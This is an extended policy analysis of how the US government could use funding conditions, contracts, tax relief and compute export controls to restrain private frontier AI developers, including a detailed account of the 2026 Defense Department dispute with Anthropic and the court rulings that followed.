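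NIH's safety guidelines for genetic engineering are the best-known condition of this type. An institution, including a private company, that takes any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must apply the guidelines to all such research it conducts or sponsors, "irrespective of the source of funding" (NIH, 2024). If it breaks them, even in a privately funded project, NIH can stop funding all the institution's research of this kind or make it seek approval for each new project.

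The guidelines also apply when an institution develops genetic material with NIH money and later takes part in testing it on people, whoever pays for the test. Similar guidelines for AI could cover any model that a company builds with federally funded data or code. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the biosafety committees that review the research must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, so the public can also learn something about privately funded experiments.

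But if an institution receives no NIH money for this kind of research, NIH can only invite it to comply. Outside the United States, the guidelines generally apply only to projects that NIH supports.

The agency could add a clause to the chatbot company's contract that forbids unsupervised AI research in all the company's training runs. The clause would have to cover parent companies and subsidiaries. Otherwise, the company could sign through a small subsidiary that trains nothing. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

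Leaving the contract would be much cheaper. If the company earns $10 million a year in profit from it, the company should refuse any condition that costs more than that. Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so even a short delay to a new model could cost a leading developer more than the contract is worth.

### Clauses that bind suppliers and partners

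The government can also tell recipients whom they may do business with. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describe an example from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It made recipients of federal research money follow a framework meant to get DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers. A synthesis company might receive no federal money itself, but it risked losing many of its customers if it didn't screen. (President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for a revised framework.)

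Bullock and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Contracts and grants could prohibit recipients from dealing with companies that ignore the government's safety conditions. They call this "novel and aggressive" but think it would probably survive in court. Such a prohibition could affect some companies that forgo federal money. The chatbot company, for example, might still need to rent compute from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle after dropping its own contract, and all four sell to the government.

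But the cloud companies could also refuse. A provider set to receive a large share of Anthropic's planned compute spending might prefer to give up some federal business.

### Exclusion from future money

Excluding violators from future funding means they can lose more than their current award. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, for example, the penalty can be up to five years without life science funding. In procurement, agencies can debar a contractor after fraud or seriously poor performance, usually for up to three years. They may do this only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

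The threat of exclusion might change the chatbot company's behaviour if the company hopes to sell much more to the government later, but it will matter little if the company expects to earn nearly everything from businesses and consumers.

### Who can impose a condition?

For contracts, the president can do a fair amount without Congress. The Procurement Act lets the president set policies that give the government an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing. Courts have generally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between a condition and that purpose. Bullock and colleagues consider this test lenient and expect that an order putting safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts would pass it.

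The government would probably write such a condition into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its common rulebook for purchasing. The rulebook already requires clauses about ozone-depleting chemicals in contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners. An AI clause could forbid contractors from releasing any sufficiently advanced model that hasn't passed a safety review. This would amount to a licensing system, but only for companies that take federal money.

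Court rulings make this less certain than the memorandum suggests. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts sided with challengers to President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. In November 2024 the appeals court in San Francisco held that the Procurement Act did not allow him to set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The appeals court in New Orleans upheld the same minimum wage three months later.

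A requirement to test the model that an agency is buying should survive a legal challenge under either view, because it concerns the quality of the purchase. A ban on unsupervised AI research throughout the company is harder to defend. The government could argue that a developer that loses control of its systems is an unreliable supplier, but a sceptical judge might see the ban as an attempt to regulate the industry through a contract for one product.

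Grant conditions rest mainly on Congress's power to spend money for the general welfare, so the president has less freedom to create them. In 2018 the San Francisco court struck down an order by President Trump that would have withheld grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities. Congress had provided the money without authorising that condition.

Agencies still have some discretion. Congress debated bills on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s but never passed one, and NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants anyway. Recipients may also find it harder to fight an agency now. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH leave many grants cancelled while a lawsuit continued, because researchers seeking the grant money probably have to sue in a special court for claims against the government. They can still challenge the policy behind a cancellation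 in an ordinary court, so a recipient might need two lawsuits.

### What happened when Anthropic refused a condition

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, accept fewer safety limits as a condition of its contracts. In January the department ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

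Hegseth's announcement is the closest the government has come to the supplier clause that Bullock and colleagues had in mind, and it failed in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government conceded it had no statutory basis. The memorandum may still be right, because Hegseth only posted the ban on social media, whereas the Procurement Act would support a clause in the purchasing rules. But a court would probably scrutinize any clause that tried to control contractors' unrelated business.

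The judge distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. Nobody disputed that the department, as a customer, could choose another AI supplier, but barring Anthropic from every agency and telling other companies to avoid it went well beyond that. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the department could have used milder tools. Ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving a debarred company most subcontracts above $45,000. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard chatbot.

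The department had also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude, Anthropic's model, for their other work. The judge set the designation aside because the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open disagreement over contract terms.

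In September the government won a separate case in Washington over a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The appeals court ruled 2–1 that the department could bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The dissenting judge warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or face the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC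 v. United States Department of War*.

If the decision stands, a future government could demand a safety clause and exclude developers that refuse it. But the 2018 law protects the government's own systems, and it is hard to see how a company would endanger them by training a risky model in its own data centre for other customers.

The dispute also supports Bullock and colleagues' view that a company can escape a condition by forgoing federal money. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It refused the condition anyway, and its third-quarter revenue exceeded that of the whole first half of the year. It might have done worse if the California court had not acted early to block the ban on contractors dealing with it.

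### When does a condition violate free speech?

Even Congress can't attach whatever conditions it likes to public money. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even when it didn't have to offer the benefit. The Supreme Court has applied this doctrine to speech in several funding cases.

The rule at issue in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) barred clinics from using federal family planning money for abortion counselling. The US Supreme Court upheld it because it limited only the funded project. Clinics could still offer the counselling with other money if they kept the two programmes physically and financially separate.

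In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a much broader condition. Some law schools restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Under an act of Congress, a whole university could lose federal funds if any part of it did this. The Court reasoned that giving recruiters access was conduct rather than speech, that the schools could still criticise the military, and that Congress could have required access without offering any money.

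In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court found that the requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme, because an organisation can't profess a belief while it spends federal money and drop it when it spends its own.

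For AI, these cases suggest roughly the following ranking, from safest to weakest.

| Condition on an AI company | Closest precedent | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model the agency buys and report accidents with it | *Rust* | Very safe |
| Have a person approve AI-run experiments throughout the company | *FAIR* | Fairly safe if Congress enacts it, doubtful as an executive order |
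| Do no business with developers that break the rule | Hegseth's ban | Doubtful without a clear statute |
| Publish no research on training methods, even if privately funded | *Open Society* | Weak |
| Declare publicly that more capable AI is too dangerous to build | *Open Society* | Almost certainly unconstitutional |

The safest condition would do little to slow private training. The company-wide rule on experiments would slow it the most, and *FAIR* is a good precedent for that rule because Congress could probably impose it directly. A developer might reply that training a model is a form of speech. In 1999 the San Francisco court treated encryption source code as speech, in a decision it later withdrew. The speech argument seems stronger for publishing a model than for letting AI agents run experiments on a company's own chips.

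A funding condition is lawful partly because the recipient can turn down the money. In the *Open Society* case, the Court repeated that an organisation that dislikes a condition can normally do so. That is reassuring for free speech, but a frontier developer would avoid a safety rule the same way.

### The spending rule that stops embryo-editing trials

One US spending rule stops privately funded work. Since December 2015, Congress has added a provision, called a rider, to the annual law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rider bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge applications for clinical trials that use human embryos with heritable genetic changes, and the law treats any such application as if the agency had never received it.

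Normally, a company can start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the 30 days never begin, so the trial would be illegal even if private money paid for all of it.

The rider works because an older law forbids companies to test new drugs and biological products on people without the FDA's permission. Laboratory research needs no such permission, and in 2017 a team in Oregon edited human embryos with non-federal money. The rider also blocks a technique, allowed in Britain, for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease. The rider lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full committee put it back.

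Frontier AI has no comparable approval step. As of December 2026, no US law requires a company to get federal permission before it trains a frontier model, so agencies have no applications to ignore. Congress could block other approvals, such as the federal permits that some new data centres and power plants need. That would slow construction, but developers could still train models in their existing data centres. To copy the embryo rider, Congress would first have to require a licence for frontier training. Bullock and colleagues think a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

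### Tax relief, loans, land and shares

The government could also attach conditions to public support other than research funding, and developers would find some of it harder to give up than a grant or a small contract.

Tax relief may offer the most leverage. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research and most new equipment immediately instead of over several years. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $20 billion of chips can cut its tax bill by $4.2 billion that year. The company would otherwise get the deductions later, so much of the benefit is in the timing, but early cash is valuable to a company that is building quickly.

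Congress could reserve the faster deduction for developers that follow certain safety rules. This would reach companies that sell nothing to the government, and few of them would give up billions to avoid a testing requirement. It would matter less to a developer that makes no profit and so owes little tax. The tax authorities couldn't add the condition themselves, and free speech protections would limit what Congress could require. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring veterans to sign a loyalty oath to get a tax exemption.

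The conditions on a loan can bind a borrower for many years, but the borrower is often not an AI company. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation, an electricity company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the power. An AI safety condition in the loan would have bound Constellation, and would have applied to Microsoft only if the two companies had written it into their own contract.

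The government can write conditions into leases of federal land. President Biden's January 2025 order offered federal sites for AI data centres and planned to have developers evaluate the national security risks of models they built there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, though his administration still offers federal land for data centres. A lease condition can last as long as the data centre does, and it applies to the models trained there no matter who pays for them. But developers can build on private land instead, so the government has leverage only if its sites offer something scarce, such as a quick connection to the power grid.

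The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly in return for grants it had already promised. It gets no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it little control. A similar stake in a frontier developer would give the government a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly.

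A "golden share" gives far more control because it carries a veto over particular decisions. The US government got one in US Steel in 2025, and the president can use it to block the company from moving its headquarters or production abroad. A golden share in a frontier developer could carry a veto over the largest training runs, even those funded privately. But US Steel and its Japanese buyer, Nippon Steel, accepted the golden share because they needed federal approval for the sale. A developer that can raise money privately and needs no approval would have little reason to agree to one.

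## How much leverage does a government have as a customer?

The US government buys too little from most frontier developers to change how they do research by withdrawing its business. It can hurt them more through their other customers, many of which also sell to the government. In 2026 the Defense Department put both kinds of pressure on Anthropic, which still refused the department's contract terms, but its competitors were willing to take over the work.

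### What the government spends

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches its revenue in the third, the company will take in about $50 billion that year, and the agreement could provide about 0.2% of it.

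OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Even if the department spent the full $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue. For Google, whose parent company takes in more than $400 billion a year, it would be about 0.05%. The government probably has more influence over xAI, because the rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, earns a substantial part of its revenue from NASA and the military.

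Government contracts mattered more when the developers were smaller. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, was about $9 billion when 2025 ended and had passed $65 billion by July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. In those seven months, $100 million a year went from 1.1% of its revenue to 0.15%. (The later figure may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies in full.)

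Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for AI models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to these agencies for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably hoped to win paying customers later, so if an agency cancelled, they would lose future sales but hardly any current revenue.

The government would have to spend about $12 billion a year on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to provide a tenth of the companies' current annualized revenue combined. That is nearly three times the federal AI research budget for fiscal 2025.

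### What a developer can lose indirectly

The best evidence on indirect losses comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The company told the California district court that if the government barred it from all business with federal agencies and defence contractors, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. If that means $2–5 billion, the loss would be 20 to 50 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement, or 4–10% of Anthropic's likely revenue for the year. As the plaintiff, Anthropic has good reason to make its losses look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

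Contractors build Claude into products they sell to agencies, or use it to make those products. After the government announced its measures in February, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work at the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. Anthropic is more exposed to this pressure than a developer that sells mainly to consumers would be, because businesses provide about 80% of its revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026).

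Some contractors may go further than the law requires. The designation that survived in court covers only the Defense Department's own systems and contractors' work for it, but lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic also warns more broadly that the government's attitude towards the company could disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies list many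 risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how large the losses are likely to be.

Developers also need security approvals for government work. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. A company that lost such a clearance could not quickly return to classified work, but it could still train models and sell them to other customers.

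The cloud companies that supply frontier developers have more government business to lose. Since 2022 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have shared a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which runs until 2028. That averages less than $2 billion a year for all four companies, compared with more than $100 billion a year in revenue for Amazon's cloud division alone. Intelligence agencies also buy cloud services, but how much they spend is secret. Judging by the public figures, the cloud companies could also afford to refuse a demand that threatened their AI business.

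### How a purchasing rule works

Suppose an agency wants to buy the chatbot from the earlier example for $50 million a year, but worries that it will hide its mistakes. The agency writes a requirement, for instance that the model must report its failures in at least 95 of 100 test tasks. It then publishes an invitation to bid, called a solicitation, that states the requirement and how officials will check it. A clause in the winning company's contract makes the requirement binding.

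Before its staff use the chatbot, the agency tests it or pays a laboratory to do so. During the contract, officials can audit the company's records and repeat the tests on each new version. If the chatbot fails, they can reject it, demand a correction, withhold payment or terminate the contract. The government can usually also end a contract for its own convenience, even if the company has not breached it, as long as it pays for the work already done.

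The Defense Department used a similar process for Claude. The department and the cloud companies tested each new version before approving it for use, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

Purchasing rules have several weaknesses. If no bidder can meet a requirement, the agency has nothing to buy, so officials have a reason to set requirements that companies already meet. Federal rules also encourage agencies to buy commercial products on terms that ordinary customers would accept. And agencies often get models through a cloud company or contractor, so a clause in the agency's contract may not bind the developer unless the intermediary includes it in its own contract with the developer.

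### What federal rules ask of developers

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the main rules for how civilian agencies buy AI. In April 2025 it told them to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and to prefer American products. Agencies' contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, agencies must test a system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and have people oversee it. These rules exempt national security systems.

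In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks this rule and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay to have its model removed. In its December 2025 guidance, OMB told agencies to get basic documents about each model from its supplier, including the acceptable-use policy, and to make sure users can report bad outputs.

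More recent rules have pushed developers to drop restrictions. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced an "any lawful use" requirement. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, proposed a similar clause for civilian AI contracts.

These rules cover an agency's data, money and users, and what the agency may do with a model. They do not limit how a developer trains its next model or whether it lets AI systems carry out research.

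### Rules on the product and rules on the research

A developer can meet a rule about its product by making a special version for the government. Anthropic has supplied one, Claude Gov, to national security agencies since March 2025. It had fewer usage restrictions than the commercial model, and its safety monitoring could record risky requests but not block them. Anthropic could just as easily build a stricter version for the government without changing anything else.

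A rule on how a company makes its product affects more of its work than a rule on the product itself. In 2022 the US government began requiring software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, such as protecting the computers they used to build their software. The White House made this optional in January 2026. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to attest that a person had approved every AI-run experiment that contributed to the model it was selling. Developers reuse code and methods from one model to the next, so the rule might cover a good part of their research.

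| Purchasing rule | What it covers | How the agency can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must pass safety tests | The version the agency buys | Run the tests | Other versions and all research |
| The supplier must report accidents and changes | The version the agency buys and its updates | Inspect records | Accidents with unreleased models |
| A person must approve the AI-run experiments behind the model | Research that led to the version the agency buys | Require signed statements and audit them | Research on future models |
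| A person must approve all the company's AI-run experiments | All the company's research | Send inspectors and protect whistleblowers | Companies that don't sell to the government |

Rules further down the table restrain more research but are harder to check. An agency can test a chatbot in its own offices, but it can't tell from the chatbot's answers how the company ran its experiments.

Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no way to interfere with a model the Defense Department had already installed. Bot Mutiny reports that the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The reply unintentionally gave supporters of research rules an argument, because a customer that will need future versions has a legitimate interest in how the supplier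 develops them. But a rule covering all of a company's research would still face the legal doubts described in the previous section.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The department asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military users, allowing them, for example, to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

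Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions the company refused to drop. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate how much AI could expand surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

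Anthropic refused, and President Trump and Hegseth announced the measures described in the previous section. Within days, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that relied on Claude. Yet Emil Michael, the negotiator for Hegseth's department, was still discussing a contract. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

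The California court blocked the measures on 26 March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse, the appeals court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage military purchasing during an armed conflict. In their final decisions, issued in August and September, the California court again ruled against the government and the appeals court again ruled in its favor.

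That second designation is still in force. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to take it.

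The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its military contracts, but the company's total revenue grew about sevenfold in the first seven months of the year. Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, so this growth doesn't prove that the dispute did little harm. Government lawyers pointed to the company's rising valuation, but the judge in California answered that the rise reflected her March order and did not show that the measures would have been harmless.

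### Who had the better case?

The government argues that the military can't rely on a supplier that wants a say in how it uses a product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. Michael said he came to doubt that Anthropic would let its software keep working after one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He also said the company had suggested that officials call it for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

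Anthropic replies that it can't see the military's requests to Claude, and can't alter or switch off a model the military has installed. It could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The department had used Claude under those restrictions since 2024 and had granted Anthropic its security clearance during that time. Amodei had also told the department that he didn't object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

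The government had a strong case for changing suppliers but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk. In California, its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Concern about future versions is more reasonable, because tests can miss behaviour a developer has trained into a model, but that concern applies to every developer.

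### Would the same pressure work for restraint?

The department wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits, so the dispute offers only indirect evidence about a government's leverage to slow developers down. Slowing frontier research would probably be harder, because every leading developer would have to agree. Any that refused could keep going and overtake the others. A customer that wants fewer restrictions needs only one capable supplier to agree, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the contract still protected against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

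A developer would also give up more by agreeing to restraint. Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms without changing its research or losing any revenue, but it refused on principle. A company asked to delay its next model would also have a strong commercial reason to refuse.

On the other hand, some developers might welcome a limit that also applied to their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and might accept a safety clause more readily than Anthropic accepted the department's demand. But a purchasing rule can't assure them that competitors will slow down, because a competitor can avoid the rule by no longer selling to the government.

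A legal order worked much faster than purchasing pressure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, according to Fortune (2026). The Defense Department had spent months trying to change two contract terms.

Purchasing pressure can even weaken the limits developers set for themselves. Trade associations told the California court that other contractors feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's catastrophic risks. A company that wants to restrict dangerous uses of its models now has to consider whether it could lose government business by doing so.

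### When the government needs the models

The department took longer than planned to remove Claude. It had aimed to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of several systems, including Maven, a Palantir platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was still moving its classified work to other models in September. It announced the end of its use of Claude only in October, according to the Korean news site iNews24, which cites the BBC. Hegseth's order in February had called Anthropic a national security risk, but even that order required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months.

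Still, the department switched. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells to the military and has reason to play down any disruption, but the military did have alternatives from OpenAI, Google and xAI. As long as several developers offer similar models, the government can exclude one and tolerate the disruption.

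A government is more dependent on a company that has something the others lack. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and gave some government partners access. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA reportedly began using Mythos that month. OMB was preparing to let other agencies use it even as government lawyers defended the designation in court.

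If every leading developer refused a safety condition, the government would be in a much worse position. It would have to drop the condition, exempt the agencies that most wanted the models, or make do with older or openly available ones. Defence and intelligence agencies would probably ask for exemptions first. Agencies would have to give up tools built into their daily work, while the developers would lose a small part of their revenue. The government could bargain more effectively if it set the condition before agencies came to rely on the models. OMB's advice to avoid dependence on one supplier would help if a single company refused, but not if they all did.

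## Can control of computing power restrain private developers?

Frontier developers can do without government money, but they need chips. A government can locate large groups of chips, restrict who gets them and measure how much they compute, so compute gives it more leverage over private companies than its research budget does. So far, the United States has used that leverage almost entirely against foreign users, especially Chinese ones, while American developers may buy as many chips as they can afford. The leverage also weakens over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

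### Why compute is easier to control than money or ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the data and algorithms used in AI. A chip has a physical location and only one company can use it at a time, whereas datasets, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost.

There are four reasons to think that controlling computing power could restrain private developers. Compute is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to deliver chips. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and work out how many operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of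 the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Computing power differs from research funding most in its supply chain. Stem cell scientists found other funders, but a developer cut off from the usual chip suppliers would have no comparable alternative.

By controlling computing power, a government could see who is training large models, steer chips towards some uses or enforce limits on others. Sastry and colleagues describe twelve possible mechanisms, from an international chip registry to hardware that needs several parties' approval before a risky training run can start. They disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable, and some of the mechanisms still need basic research.

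### Chip production

The United States restricts chip production mainly by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send advanced equipment to China. A year later it extended the requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that even the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix now need annual licences for shipments of chipmaking tools.

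Chip factories must also check who is ordering. If a designer without US approval orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must presume it is a restricted AI chip. A November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A restricted company can get around these checks by ordering through another company. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, which had apparently made it for a different Chinese company. China is also building its own chip industry, though that takes years.

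None of these rules limits how many chips the factories may make for American developers.

### Export licences

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain foreign users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets licences for AI chips. The controls apply to the exporter and to anyone who later moves the chips to another country or user abroad.

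In guidance of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are delivered. But a licence is now easier to get. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there, and guard against misuse by remote customers.

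Companies evade the controls by smuggling chips or buying them through subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's system of worldwide chip licences. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may then have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS responded that such companies had needed licences since 2023. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips and that some of these chips may have gone to China.

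A Chinese company could also use chips in another country over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows the centre will give "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

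Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips, by the company's published specifications. Data centres that work as a unit count together, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

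The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. But companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American developer can therefore still equip a data centre in Brazil with the newest chips.

Export controls may even help American developers, because chips that can't go to China are available to other buyers. The condition about sufficient US supply directly protects their access. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to take two models offline, but it applied to finished models rather than chips and did not stop the company from training new ones.

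### Cloud customer checks

A new rule requires chip exporters and overseas data centres to investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership by a company from a restricted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around the existing limits on shipments.

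A customer could still evade the rule by hiding its identity behind a shell company, or by renting from several unconnected data centres and staying below the limit at each. The rule also doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is not an export.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office. The House of Representatives has since passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. The bill would put remote access directly under the export control law, so BIS would no longer have to regulate it through chip shipments.

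Identity checks on cloud customers would reveal little about American developers. Amazon, for example, already knows that Anthropic is its customer. To restrain a domestic company, the law would have to limit what cloud providers let known customers do with their chips, for instance by forbidding unapproved training runs above a certain size. Cloud companies couldn't escape such a law by giving up their government contracts.

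### Reporting of large training runs

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to notify the European Commission within two weeks once training reaches 10^25 operations. California uses 10^26 operations to decide which developers its frontier AI law covers.

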